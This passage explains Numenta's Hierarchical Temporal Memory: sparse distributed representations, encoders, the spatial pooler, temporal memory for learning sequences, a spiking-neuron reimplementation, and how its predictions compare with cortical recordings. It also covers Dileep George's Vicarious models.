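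The engineering reason, according to Maltoni, is that a node's memory grows with the data if it needs a separate coincidence for nearly every variation of a pattern. When he went from 100 training digits to 7,291, the number of coincidences in the top node rose from 366 to 30,936, slightly faster than the number of digits. Numenta's software stored about 81,000 coincidences at the top level to learn 453 line drawings, which it saw in many positions. A code that uses combinations of active cells can represent far more patterns with the same number of cells. Maltoni connected the new algorithms to this problem, although Numenta had not.

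He also found it hard to teach the network anything after its initial training. Engineers trained Zeta 1 one level at a time, and any change to the groups at a low level invalidated what the levels above had learned. Numenta said the 2010 algorithms could learn continuously.

In a thread on Numenta's forum, *HTM hierarchy as implemented by numenta*, one user thought the new algorithms made more sense than Zeta 1 but pointed out that they did not yet include its hierarchy. Zeta 1 had been a hierarchy with very crude cells, and its successor was mostly a single region with better cells. So Numenta had changed its mind about which parts of the cortex were principles and which were details, without any decisive new finding about the brain.

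### George's different list

According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Dileep George*, George left Numenta in 2010 to found Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix, using money from Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz. He still believed engineers should take principles from the cortex, but he kept the probabilistic model that Numenta was giving up.

In 2017 he and his colleagues published the recursive cortical network in the journal *Science*. It is a generative model, which represents how an object produces an image, and it stores an object's outline separately from the look of its surface. It also fixes a weakness in the Zeta 1 design. A Zeta 1 coincidence might require a vertical line in one patch and another in the patch beneath, but it accepts them even if they don't line up. The new network adds sideways connections that keep neighbouring pieces of an outline aligned, as Vicarious thought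 the cortex did. It proposes letters in a pass up the hierarchy, then uses feedback in a pass down to check which parts of the image each letter accounts for, so it can separate letters that touch or overlap.

Websites at the time used CAPTCHAs, images of distorted text, to keep out automated programs. The network solved about two thirds of the text puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA service, and people in the field considered a puzzle useless if a program could solve it 1% of the time. A conventional deep network had already done better on reCAPTCHA in 2013, but only after training on an enormous number of labelled examples. Vicarious's main claim was that a model with the right assumptions built in needs far less data. The result supports that claim for letter shapes, which are mostly outline, but is weaker evidence for photographs.

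George's later work went back to sequences. In 2021 he and his colleagues described a clone-structured graph, which gives each observation several hidden copies, or clones, and learns which clone belongs to which context. Someone in a building with many similar corridors could use such a graph to work out where they are from their route. Using clones this way is very close to the 2009 idea of scoring the same coincidence separately in each chain. Numenta's 2010 algorithms also use this idea, giving each minicolumn several cells that respond to the same input in different contexts. It is probably the most durable idea to come out of Zeta 1, since George and Numenta both kept it after disagreeing about nearly everything else.

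Alphabet, Google's parent company, later bought Vicarious, whose models by then covered vision, mapping and concept learning, as the Foresight Institute's *Dileep George* notes. George moved to Google DeepMind, where he and his colleagues have used clone-structured graphs to model how the hippocampus represents space and how language models learn a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

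## How Hierarchical Temporal Memory represents its input

Numenta built its 2010 algorithms around the sparse activity that Zeta 1 had left out. Sparseness is hard to measure because experimenters using ordinary electrodes usually find the more active cells. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) avoided this problem by attaching a glass pipette to one cell at a time in awake rats, a method that works whether or not the cell is firing. Whether they played tones, sweeps, noise or natural sounds, fewer than 5% of the cells fired strongly in any 50-millisecond window, and half of the cells never responded.

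The figure depends on where researchers look and what they count as active. Hromádka and colleagues counted a cell as active if it fired at least 20 spikes per second above its usual rate, which in so short a window means one extra spike. In the part of rat cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, experimenters have reported 10–20% of cells responding, while the detailed simulation in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* predicted 2–9%. For V1, *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports super-sparse activity in awake monkeys, and *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* reports sparse activity in anaesthetised mice. But *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, which covers 847 neurons in V1 and V4 of monkeys,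 reports a continuum of sparseness and describes the code as distributed rather than strongly sparse.

Numenta generalized from the earlier findings, concluding that the cortex represents a thing by a small set of active cells in a large population, and that no single cell carries the whole meaning. Numenta claimed in its 2011 white paper that this is always true, which now looks too strong. In its software, Numenta fixed the share of active cells at about 2%. That is within the range biologists have measured, but the better argument for it is mathematical.

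### Why sparse codes are hard to confuse

The basic data structure in HTM is the sparse distributed representation (SDR), a long list of bits, only a few of which are on. Each on bit stands for some feature of the input, so two SDRs that share many on bits have similar meanings. In an ordinary code such as ASCII, by contrast, a single bit means nothing by itself, and changing one can turn an A into a C.

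An SDR has n bits, of which w are on. The overlap of two SDRs is the number of positions where both have an on bit, and they match if the overlap is at least a threshold t. The number of possible codes is C(n,w), the number of ways to choose w positions out of n. With n = 40 and w = 4 there are 91,390. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) gives n = 2048 and w = 40 as typical values, which allow about 2.4 × 10⁸⁴ codes, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

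Having plenty of codes is little use if noise makes them unrecognisable, so HTM has to accept imperfect matches. The risk is that an unrelated code will then match by accident. Suppose the system has stored one code and receives another at random. To overlap in exactly b places, the random code must have b of its on bits among the w positions that are on in the stored code, which can happen in C(w,b) ways. Its other w − b on bits must fall among the n − w remaining positions, which can happen in C(n−w, w−b) ways. Adding up every overlap from t to w and dividing by the number of codes gives the chance of a false match:

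P(false match) = Σ C(w,b) × C(n−w, w−b) / C(n,w), summed from b = t to b = w

With n = 40, w = 4 and t = 3, 4 × 36 = 144 codes overlap a given code in exactly three places and one overlaps it in all four, so 145 of the 91,390 possible codes match it, or about 1 in 630. With n = 2048, w = 40 and t = 20, the chance that a random code matches falls to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶, because two random codes of this size share only w²/n = 0.78 active bits on average.

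HTM can recognise a stored code even when half of its on bits have changed, with practically no risk of accepting an unrelated one, provided that codes are both long and sparse. If only four of 1,024 bits are on, a threshold of two matching on bits lets through one random code in 14,587. If twenty are on and the threshold is ten, it lets through fewer than one in 10¹³. With a dense code that has 32 of 64 bits on and a threshold of 16, a random code matches about 60% of the time.

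A cell doesn't need to store a whole pattern to recognise it. If it tracks only 20 of the pattern's 40 on bits and responds when ten of them appear, fewer than one random code in 10¹² will set it off. Several codes can also be merged into one list by switching on every bit that is on in any of them. Merging ten codes turns on about 18% of a 2,048-bit list, and each of the ten still matches it perfectly. Each added code makes false matches more likely, but they can still be rare. When 20 codes are merged, each with 20 of 1,024 bits on, only about one random code in five billion has all its on bits in the merged list. HTM uses merged codes to hold several predictions at once.

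Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, compared this arithmetic with real neurons. A short stretch of a pyramidal cell's dendrite produces its own spike when 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses receive signals together, much like a detector with a threshold. They varied the number of input cells, the share of them active and the number of synapses over wide ranges. A threshold of nine or more kept errors very rare, and raising it beyond 20 gained almost nothing. This agreement with biology is encouraging, but it comes partly from their own choices. They set the lower limit by accepting one error in a billion, and the upper limit by judging that extra synapses would not be worth the extra demand on the cell.

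These figures all assume random codes, and real codes are not random. Ahmad and Hawkins acknowledge this, but reply that neurons in the cortex seem to be only weakly correlated and that sparse codes have enough margin to cope with some correlation. That margin shrinks fast. If a stream only ever switched on the same 200 of the 2,048 bits, two codes would share eight bits on average, and the chance of a false match would rise from 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ to about one in a million. That may still be low enough, but the number alone no longer shows that it is.

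Useful codes should not be random, because sparse distributed representations (SDRs) are meant to give similar inputs overlapping codes. A system that gives closely overlapping codes to inputs it should distinguish will confuse them, however long the codes are.

### Encoders for numbers, dates and categories

An encoder is a program that turns raw data into bits. Purdy (2016), in *Encoding Data for HTM Systems*, models it on the cochlea, the part of the inner ear where each hair cell responds to a range of frequencies. Neighbouring cells have overlapping ranges, so two similar pitches excite many of the same cells.

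Purdy's example for numbers is an outdoor temperature between 0°F and 100°F. The designer splits the range into 100 buckets and sets the number of on bits to 21, which requires 100 + 21 − 1 = 120 bits in total. A temperature of 72°F falls in bucket 72, so the encoder switches on 21 bits in a row starting from bit 72. The run for 73°F starts one bit later and shares 20 bits with the run for 72°F, while the run for 93°F shares none with it.

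This encoder gives every temperature above 100°F the same code. A more flexible version removes this limit by choosing each bucket's bits with a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters its inputs in an apparently random but repeatable way. Neighbouring buckets still share nearly all their bits, and distant ones may share one or two by chance, which does no harm. Other encoders change what counts as similar. A logarithmic encoder treats 4,000 and 5,000 as being as close as 4 and 5. A delta encoder represents the change since the last reading, so a machine's heating pattern looks the same on a warm day as on a cold one.

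Categories with nothing in common, such as weekday and weekend, each get their own block of bits. Days of the week should share some bits with their neighbors, because Friday is a bit like Thursday, but an ordinary number encoder would put Saturday and Sunday at opposite ends of the range. Purdy therefore wraps the bits into a circle. For a position on a map, the encoder divides the ground into squares and switches on bits for the 25 squares around the current one, 20 of which stay on after a move of one square. To combine several fields, such as a temperature and a date, the designer joins their codes end to end and gives each a similar number of on bits, since a field with many more would dominate the overlap.

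Purdy proposes testing an encoder by checking that when one pair of inputs is more alike than another, its codes overlap more. Purdy acknowledges that this isn't always possible, and the temperature encoder fails the test. The codes for 20°F and 60°F share no bits, and neither do the codes for 20°F and 90°F, so an HTM can't detect from the codes that the first pair is closer.

Encoders matter for Numenta's strategy because they are not learned. Hawkins had described a machine that people would train without programming in rules or facts, but someone has to decide in advance which inputs an HTM will treat as alike. If an encoder captures pitch but ignores loudness, the system can't learn anything about loudness. Purdy also warns against encoders that adapt to the data, because a change in the codes would make everything the system had learned about the old ones obsolete. *Formal analysis of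 HTM Spatial Pooler performance under predefined operation conditions* (2016), an outside analysis, states that the quality of the encoder directly affects the performance of the whole system. Evolution designed the ear in much the same way, but no organ has evolved for sensing data such as sales figures, so a designer has to guess how to encode them.

### The spatial pooler, step by step

Encoders preserve similarity, but their output is not reliably sparse. The temperature code above has 17.5% of its bits on, and Purdy allows anything from 1% to 35%. The spatial pooler turns this uneven input into an SDR with a constant share of on bits. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) still describes the roles of the encoder and spatial pooler this way.

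The 2011 white paper gives the example of a region that receives 20,000 input bits, with 5,000 of them on at one moment and 9,000 at another. The region has 10,000 minicolumns, and the pooler activates 200 of them each time. Each minicolumn contains several cells that all receive the same input, so the pooler treats the minicolumn as a single unit.

Before any data arrives, the program assigns each minicolumn a random set of potential connections to input bits. Each potential connection has a permanence, a number between 0 and 1, and counts as connected only if its permanence reaches a threshold, which is 0.2 in the white paper. The program initially sets the permanences to random values close to the threshold, so a little experience can make or break a connection. Once connected, an input has its full effect whether the permanence is 0.21 or 0.9.

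When an input arrives, the pooler counts how many of each minicolumn's connected synapses lead to bits that are on. It multiplies this count by a boost factor to get the minicolumn's overlap score. In the later version of the algorithm, the boost factor is 1 for a minicolumn of average activity. The pooler sets very low scores to zero so that one or two stray bits cannot activate a minicolumn.

In the next step, called inhibition, the pooler ranks the scores and activates only the top 2% of minicolumns. If each minicolumn in the white paper's example had 1,000 connected synapses, the scores would average 250 with 5,000 input bits on and 450 with 9,000 on, but 200 minicolumns would win either way. Minicolumns may compete across the whole region or only with their neighbours. Local competition makes sense for images, where nearby bits come from nearby places. If a few input bits change, some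 scores change slightly, but most of the winners stay the same, so similar inputs get similar SDRs.

Only the winning minicolumns learn. For each one, the pooler raises the permanence of every potential connection whose input bit is on and lowers the rest, which is a form of Hebbian learning. *The HTM Spatial Pooler* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2017) uses a threshold of 0.5, an increase of 0.1 and a decrease of 0.02, so a connection at 0.45 becomes active after one win with its bit on. Over many wins, a connection's permanence rises if its bit is on in more than one in six of those wins, because 0.1 × 1/6 equals 0.02 × 5/6. The ratio of the increase to the decrease controls how selective a minicolumn becomes. When Cui and colleagues trained a pooler on pictures that each contained a pair of bars, most minicolumns came to respond to more than one bar. When they changed the decrease to 0.05, which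 moves the break-even point to one in three, most responded to a single bar.

Left alone, this rule favours minicolumns that happened to start well. They win, strengthen their connections and win again, while others never become active. Boosting corrects this. The pooler keeps a running average of how often each minicolumn has been active, typically over about 1,000 inputs, and compares it with the average for its neighbours:

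boost = e^(−β × (own activity − neighbours' activity))

With β = 100, as in the 2017 experiments, boosting multiplies a minicolumn's score by e², or about 7.4, if it never wins while its neighbours win 2% of the time. If it wins 4% of the time, boosting multiplies its score by about 0.14. Boosting also spreads activity over all the minicolumns, which prevents the kind of crowding that made false matches between SDRs so much more likely in the 200-bit example.

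### What Numenta measured

Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, who all worked at Numenta, judged the pooler mainly by properties they wanted it to have. Many other sparse-coding methods aim to reconstruct the original input as accurately as possible from a few active units, but Cui and colleagues were more interested in whether the next stage of HTM could use the codes. They note that no single measure is enough. For example, a pooler that always activates the same few minicolumns would be very resistant to noise but useless.

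In the basic test, Numenta's researchers repeatedly showed a pooler with 1,024 minicolumns the same 100 random patterns. Between 2% and 20% of the input bits were on, but the share of active minicolumns stayed close to 2% because the pooler ranks minicolumns by score and activates only the highest. Before training, about 30% of the minicolumns responded to none of the patterns. Afterwards, nearly every one was active about 2% of the time. Entropy, which is highest when all minicolumns are equally active, rose from 0.122 to 0.132 bits per minicolumn, out of a possible 0.1345.

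Resistance to noise improved much more. In an untrained pooler, a small change in the input changed the output a great deal. After 40 passes through the data, the researchers could switch off 40% of a pattern's on bits and switch on an equal number of off bits without changing the output. Their index of robustness, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.254 to 0.652. The test used noisy versions of patterns the pooler had already seen 40 times, so it shows that the pooler can recover familiar patterns, but not how well it handles noise in new ones.

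They then replaced all 100 patterns with new ones. Evenness and resistance to noise dropped sharply, then returned to their old levels as the pooler formed many new synapses and later pruned the ones it didn't need. It also forgot the first set, because boosting pushes every minicolumn to respond to the current data. This adaptation is useful when the data drift, but continual learning requires keeping what was learned before, which a pooler with these settings does not do.

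Another experiment simulated brain damage. After 18,000 inputs, they deleted 121 minicolumns in the middle of the region. Over a few hundred rounds of 100 inputs each, the surviving neighbours shifted their connections to cover part of the gap. When they instead blocked the middle of the input and left the minicolumns alone, the region reorganised within a few rounds. They point out that cortex also adjusts faster to damage in the eye than to damage in the cortex itself. The simulation matches that order, but it reveals little about the actual times, which are minutes for damage in the eye and weeks or months for damage in the cortex.

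Their only test on real data was a forecast of taxi demand in New York, using passenger counts for every half hour. They fed the count, the time of day and the day of the week through encoders into three versions of the pooler, each with the rest of an HTM system behind it. The version with learning and boosting made the smallest errors throughout. The version that learned without boosting did about as well as one with random connections that never learned, so the Hebbian rule alone helped little on this task. This suggests that sparse codes and an even spread of activity matter more than which features the minicolumns learn, though one data set can't show how general that is.

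### What the pooler keeps from biology and what it drops

The pooler keeps the competition that makes cortical activity sparse, and it learns mainly by making and breaking synapses. Its potential connections come from the fact that a synapse can form only where an axon passes close to a dendrite. It also keeps the way inputs near the cell body add up roughly in proportion to their number. Boosting is modeled on the way cortical neurons adjust their own excitability.

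Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) leaves out the timing of spikes. An HTM cell is either activated by its input, predicting, or inactive, and it changes state in discrete steps. Most neuroscientists think the rate at which a cell fires carries information, but Numenta found no need to represent rates once many cells together represented each input.

HTM also drops graded synaptic strength. The white paper argues that real synapses sometimes fail to pass on a spike, so the brain cannot depend on precise strengths. That is a sensible argument against high precision but a weaker one against any gradation. Ahmad and Hawkins say that whether synapses are binary is heavily debated, and that their results depend on sparseness and would hold with graded values. HTM still stores a graded strength for every synapse, called permanence, but uses it to decide how easily the connection can be lost and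 ignores it when adding up the inputs.

HTM also replaces the inhibitory cells with a sorting step, and researchers have shown that simulated spiking neurons can carry out the same competition. It is harder to explain how all the cells in a minicolumn come to have the same input connections. HTM gives them one shared dendrite, which has no equivalent in biology, according to the white paper. Cui and colleagues suggest two ways real tissue might produce the shared connections. An inhibitory cell could guide learning in the excitatory cells of its minicolumn, or a single excitatory cell could receive the signal from the thalamus and pass it to the others. Something like the second arrangement exists briefly during early development, but nobody knows whether it exists in adults.

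Boosting may be the part that differs most from the recordings. It pushes every minicolumn towards being active 2% of the time, whereas Hromádka and colleagues found that activity in the rat's auditory cortex was very uneven, with about 16% of the neurons producing half of the spontaneous spikes.

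## How Hierarchical Temporal Memory learns and predicts sequences

The spatial pooler models only the synapses near a cell's body. A pyramidal cell has several hundred of those and thousands more farther out on its dendrites, where a single active synapse has almost no effect on whether the cell fires. For years neuroscientists struggled to explain what so many weak inputs were for. Hawkins and Ahmad (2016), in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, propose that the distant synapses let a cell predict its own activity. A network of such cells can then learn sequences, which the spatial pooler can't do because it processes each input independently of the previous one.

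### A cell that predicts when it will fire

Most artificial neurons, including those in deep learning, are "point neurons" that combine all their inputs in a single weighted sum. A real dendrite can produce its own spike, called an NMDA spike, when enough neighbouring synapses are active together. The spike weakens on its way to the cell body, where it raises the voltage, often for 50 milliseconds or more, but usually not enough to make the cell fire.

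Other researchers had already suggested that each stretch of dendrite, or segment, works as a separate pattern detector. But a small network of point neurons could do the same computation, so it was unclear what a brain or a machine gained from active dendrites. Hawkins and Ahmad answered that inputs to different parts of the cell have different functions.

Proximal synapses, near the cell body, carry signals from the senses or from lower regions, and only they make the cell fire. Basal dendrites spread from the base of the cell and receive signals mostly from nearby cells in the same region. Each basal segment learns to recognise activity that tends to come just before the cell fires. When that activity recurs, the segment raises the cell's voltage, putting it in what Hawkins and Ahmad call the predictive state. Apical dendrites reach up to layer 1, where feedback from higher regions arrives,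 and can put the cell into the same state.

Bennett (2020), in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, compares a segment to a logical "and", because it responds only when enough of its inputs are active together, and the cell body to an "or", because any one segment is enough to make the cell predictive. A cell with 6,000 synapses that uses about 20 for each pattern can recognise about 300 patterns. On this theory, most of the patterns a neuron recognises never make it fire.

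Several patterns can share one segment, because activity is sparse and random patterns seldom match. In the 2015 preprint of *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, Hawkins and Ahmad calculate the chance of a false match for a segment that stores six patterns, using 20 synapses for each, when 1% of 200,000 cells are active. If ten active synapses are enough to trigger the segment, a random pattern will do so about four times in ten million. If it takes 15, the chance is below two in a trillion.

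Their simulated version, the HTM neuron, has 128 basal segments with up to 40 synapses each.

### One step of temporal memory

The network in the 2016 paper has 2,048 minicolumns with 32 cells each, or 65,536 cells. All 32 cells in a minicolumn receive the same proximal input, but their basal segments recognise different patterns. For every input, the spatial pooler or a similar process selects 40 winning minicolumns. Temporal memory, the part of HTM that learns sequences, then determines which cells in those minicolumns become active, makes new predictions and updates the synapses. Numenta called this part the temporal pooler in its 2011 white paper.

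If a winning minicolumn has cells in the predictive state, only those cells become active. If it has none, all 32 become active, which HTM programmers call bursting. Hawkins and Ahmad suggest that this happens in real tissue because a cell in the predictive state is already close to its firing threshold. It fires slightly earlier than its neighbours when the input arrives, and fast inhibitory cells then silence the rest. If no cell is in the predictive state, they all fire together. The software doesn't simulate this timing. It applies the result as a rule to each minicolumn separately, so an input that is only partly expected makes some minicolumns burst and not others.

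To predict the next input, the program checks every basal segment on every cell:

a cell becomes predictive if, on at least one segment, the number of connected synapses from active cells > θ

The threshold θ is around 15, and a synapse is connected if its permanence is above 0.5. The predictions determine which cells can become active at the next step.

Learning depends on how the previous prediction turned out. If a cell was predictive and then became active, the program reinforces the segment that made it predictive. If a minicolumn burst, the program has to choose one of its 32 cells to represent this input in this context from now on. It picks the cell with the segment that came closest to recognising the previous activity, even though the segment stayed below its threshold. If no segment comes close, the software picks a cell at random and grows a new segment on it, with 20 to 40 potential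 synapses to a sample of the cells active a moment earlier. Reinforcing a segment changes the permanence of each of its potential synapses:

change = p⁺ − p⁻ if the source cell was active at the previous step, and −p⁻ if it was not

Both p⁺ and p⁻ are usually below 0.1, and p⁺ is the larger. If p⁺ = 0.05 and p⁻ = 0.01, a synapse that starts at 0.42 connects after three repetitions and loses 0.01 whenever its source is inactive. New connections therefore start to form the first time a pattern appears but affect the network's behaviour only after several repetitions, which keeps one-off noise out of its predictions. When a segment predicts activity that doesn't occur, all its synapses lose a little permanence.

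Each update needs only information available at the cell and its neighbours. Deep learning usually calculates an error for the whole network and sends it backwards through every layer, which is hard to imagine neurons doing. It is also hard to imagine neurons choosing the best-matching cell in a bursting minicolumn, which turned out to be HTM's least biological step.

### ABCD and XBCY

Suppose the network repeatedly receives the sequences ABCD and XBCY, where each letter is an input with its own set of 40 minicolumns. It should learn to predict D after ABC and Y after XBC. Both contexts end in BC, so the network can distinguish them only if its code for C depends on whether A or X came first.

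At first every input is unexpected and every minicolumn bursts. As ABCD repeats, one cell in each of B's minicolumns grows a segment that recognises A. These 40 cells are B′. One cell in each of C's minicolumns learns to recognise B′, giving C′, and one in each of D's learns to recognise C′. Eventually A makes the B′ cells predictive, B then activates only those cells, and the same happens for C and D.

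When X comes before B for the first time, the network has not predicted B, so B's minicolumns burst. The burst includes the B′ cells, so the network predicts C′ and then, wrongly, D. The program also picks a cell in each of B's minicolumns to learn the link from X. These cells, B″, will mostly differ from B′. Once the link is strong enough, X leads to B″ alone. The C′ cells have not learned a link from B″, so C bursts and acquires a second code, C″, which learns to predict Y. The network separates the two sequences one element at a time, over several repetitions.

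If the network now receives B and C without A or X before them, the input could belong to either sequence. B bursts, which makes both C′ and C″ predictive. C then activates both sets of cells, which predict D and Y. Whichever arrives next activates the right cells for its sequence. Hawkins and Ahmad calculate that a network can hold dozens of predictions at once without confusing them, because each involves few cells.

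Numenta illustrated the same idea in 2011 with two sentences, one in which the speaker ate a pear and one in which the speaker has eight pears. "Ate" and "eight" sound the same, so some neurons must respond to both in the same way. But a listener who knows the sentences expects different words to follow, so other neurons must respond differently. In HTM, the minicolumns represent the sound, and which cells are active within them represents its context.

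With one active cell in each of 40 minicolumns and 32 cells to choose from each time, an input has 32⁴⁰ possible codes, or about 10⁶⁰, so it can be represented in an enormous number of contexts. Two codes chosen at random share 40/32 = 1.25 cells on average. A segment needs about 15 to respond, so one that recognises the first code will practically never respond to the second.

In practice, memory limits how many contexts, or sequences leading up to an input, the network can learn. If each cell can recognise 200 patterns, the 32 cells of a minicolumn can recognise 6,400 between them. Each context uses up one of those patterns in each of the input's 40 minicolumns, so the network can learn at most 6,400 contexts for that input, and fewer if other inputs use the same minicolumns.

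### Predicting further ahead

In the 2011 version, a region could predict several steps ahead. Numenta gives the example of a melody that runs from A to G. After receiving B, the region predicts C, D, E and F. When C arrives, the region's output drops B and adds G. The input has changed completely, but four of the five notes represented in the output are the same as before. Numenta hoped that stacking regions would make the output more stable at each level, so that a higher region could represent the whole tune while a lower one followed the notes. This is why it used the word "pooler". The 2016 equations predict only the next input.

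Hawkins and Ahmad assign longer-range predictions to the apical dendrites instead. Suppose a higher region sends down the same signal throughout ABCD, and the B′, C′ and D′ cells all learn to recognise it. When the signal appears again, all of these cells become predictive at once, and the network interprets any matching input as part of ABCD. An input that doesn't fit makes its minicolumns burst. This is a simple account of what feedback in the cortex might do, which Hawkins had complained was missing from neuroscience. However, the paper's simulations do not include apical dendrites, and Hawkins and Ahmad acknowledge that researchers are still working out how apical and basal signals interact in real cells.

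### Capacity and damage

The estimate of the network's overall capacity is calculated, not simulated. With 65,536 cells that can each recognise 200 patterns, the network can store about 13 million patterns. Each transition from one input to the next uses 40 of these, one in each winning minicolumn, which leaves room for roughly 320,000 transitions. Capacity is proportional to the number of cells in a minicolumn and to the number of patterns each cell can recognise. The network stores transitions rather than whole sequences, and it does not record how many sequences it has learned or how long they are.

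Hawkins and Ahmad simulated learning by giving the network a stream that mixed random inputs with repeated six-element sequences such as XABCDE and YABCFG, designed so that no method could predict more than half of the inputs. The network reached that 50% limit after about 2,500 inputs. A version with only one cell per minicolumn, which cannot represent context, reached about 33%. When they changed the sequences at input 3,000, accuracy fell, then recovered as the network learned the new ones. These results show that the extra cells represent context, as the theory requires. They are weaker evidence of general ability, because the sequences repeated exactly and the comparison was with a deliberately limited version of the same network.

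They then switched off randomly chosen cells in a trained network. Losing up to 40% of the cells had almost no effect on accuracy, because segments have more synapses than they need to reach their threshold. A segment with 30 synapses and a threshold of 15 still has about 18 working inputs after 40% of the cells are lost. When they switched off more than 40%, accuracy dropped, but it recovered as the network relearned the sequences with the surviving cells.

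### Rebuilding the algorithm with spiking neurons

HTM cells change state in steps with no set duration, and the programmer writes the rules that choose which cells learn. In *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons*, Bouhadjar, Wouters and colleagues (2022) tested whether the algorithm still works without these shortcuts. Their network has 2,100 excitatory neurons in 14 groups of 150. Each group responds to one letter, as that letter's minicolumns do in HTM. Voltages rise and decay continuously, and signals take time to travel. When enough synapses on a neuron's dendrite are active together, the dendrite produces a 60-millisecond plateau of current.

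They also let the cells race. An incoming letter drives all 150 neurons in its group, but those with an active dendrite fire a fraction of a millisecond to a few milliseconds earlier than the rest. Once about 20 have fired, they trigger an inhibitory neuron, which silences the other 130. If the letter was not predicted, no neurons have a head start and all 150 fire. HTM's two types of response therefore follow from ordinary properties of neurons, at least when inhibition is this fast and strong.

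Bouhadjar and colleagues replaced HTM's rule for choosing a cell in a bursting minicolumn with a form of self-regulation, or homeostasis. Before learning, all the neurons in a group fire together, so a simple Hebbian rule would strengthen the connections to all of them and give every context much the same code. HTM avoids this by strengthening only the connections to the chosen cell. The researchers considered whether inhibition on the dendrites could do the same in a brain, but it would need extremely fast synapses and finely tuned settings. With homeostasis, a neuron's connections grow more slowly if it becomes predictive more than about once during a pass through the training sequences, and faster if it does so less often. Different contexts then tend to recruit different neurons. Random differences in the initial permanences and wiring that allows only 20% of the possible connections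 also help.

The rebuilt network's prediction error fell to zero after about 30 passes through a pair of four-letter sequences with two letters in common. It needed about 40 passes for six overlapping five-letter sequences, at most twice as many as Numenta's original code needed on the same task. It also learned two twelve-letter sequences that differ only in their first and last letters, so it had to remember the first letter through ten shared ones to predict the last.

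Restoring timing to the model revealed limits that the original could not have. The network learned only when the letters came between 10 and 75 milliseconds apart. At shorter intervals, the next letter arrived before the prediction was ready, and at longer ones, the dendrite's plateau had already ended. Longer plateaus might extend the range to half a second, but learning would then be very slow without further changes. The network also depends on its neurons firing almost in unison, and under strong background noise its activity no longer reflects the context.

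Bennett raises the same problem with a simple example. Someone who hears "A", "B" and "C" with five-second pauses between them can easily repeat the sequence, so the cortex must be able to hold on to each item, which HTM cannot do. He proposes adding a circuit for working memory, along with mechanisms for attention and for coordinating the timing of different columns.

The spiking version also gained the ability to replay sequences. When Bouhadjar and colleagues lowered the firing threshold, an active dendrite was enough to make a neuron fire, so the first letter of a sequence set off the rest without further input. Replay was generally faster than training, and its speed did not depend on the training speed. Recordings from the hippocampus and the neocortex show similar compressed replay.

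Bouhadjar and colleagues' results are good evidence that the main idea of temporal memory, that a prediction gives some cells a head start, does not depend on HTM's simplifications. They are weaker evidence that the cortex learns this way. The researchers removed one implausible rule, but they had to match the time constant of their homeostasis to the training data, using 440 milliseconds for two sequences and 1,560 for six. Known forms of homeostasis in neurons take minutes, hours or days, and the researchers know of no biological mechanism that could adapt the time constant in this way.

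They also tried gradually strengthening existing synapses, the more familiar method, instead of growing new ones, and the network did about as well. Numenta presents learning by growing synapses as one of the principles it took from the cortex, but it appears to be unnecessary, at least for this task.

### How surprise should look in the brain

Hawkins and Ahmad listed several predictions that experiments could test. The best known is that an expected input should activate fewer cells than an unexpected one. In their network, an expected input activates 40 of the 65,536 cells, or 0.06%, and a completely unexpected one activates 1,280, or 2%. (Recordings in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* fall in between, with about 0.5% of cells responding strongly to a natural image.) The extra cells that respond to an unexpected input should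 also lie in the same minicolumns, or at least in groups that share an input and inhibit one another, since the theory doesn't need the groups to be vertical.

Hawkins and Ahmad cite recordings in which activity in the visual cortex became sparser during continuous natural stimulation. The theory fits these recordings, but they do not test it, because Hawkins and Ahmad knew of them when they wrote it. Experiments with trained sequences are a better test, and their results are mixed.

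Gavornik and Bear repeatedly showed mice four striped patterns in a fixed order, ABCD, and recorded from the visual region V1. According to *Where's the Noise?*, the familiar order later evoked more activity than the reverse order, DCBA. HTM suggests that DCBA should evoke more activity, since nearly every element of it would be unexpected. Hawkins and Ahmad could reply that the familiar order might activate fewer cells that each fire more, but HTM has no firing rates, so it doesn't predict this. A recurrent network in *Where's the Noise?* that learns from the timing of spikes reproduced the stronger response to the familiar order.

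*Learned response dynamics reflect stimulus timing and encode temporal expectation violations* reports on the activity of individual cells in the upper layers of V1. Mice saw the sequence of patterns ABCD for four days and were then tested on ABCD, ABBD and ACBD. The patterns followed one another without gaps, so in ABBD the mouse saw B for twice as long and never saw C. Activity rose when the expected C was missing, but an unexpected substitution did not produce the rise expected under theories of prediction error.

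HTM can explain the first result if the second B counts as a new, unpredicted input, but then the C after A in ACBD should also cause bursting. This is a problem for the theory, but it may not refute it. Each pattern stayed on the screen for 250 milliseconds, more than three times the longest interval the spiking network could handle with its standard settings, so V1 may have learned these sequences by some other mechanism.

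Other studies have also found strong responses to missing stimuli. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* cites one in which mice moved through a virtual environment until their V1 responses began to anticipate what came next. Leaving out an expected image then caused high activity. An HTM cell in the predictive state fires only if its input arrives, so HTM predicts no response when a stimulus is missing and nothing replaces it. A brain that responds to the absence must be comparing its prediction with the input in some way that temporal memory lacks.

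### Traces of the past and the future

A second prediction is that cortical activity at any moment should contain information about earlier inputs, because which cells fire depends on context. Hawkins and Ahmad cite early evidence of this from V1. Numenta's researchers looked for more in recordings of awake mice watching natural sequences, and Ahmad, Cui and Hawkins reported the results in an abstract in Rubchinsky, Ahn and colleagues' *26th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2017). In V1 and a neighbouring visual area, they found many more groups of cells firing together than expected by chance. Unlike the responses of single cells, these groups appeared reliably at the same point in the sequence.

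HTM predicts this result, but it would also appear if each group simply responded to the picture on the screen, since the same picture always appeared at the same point. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to show the same picture after different earlier pictures, as with B and C in the two example sequences, and check whether different cells respond.

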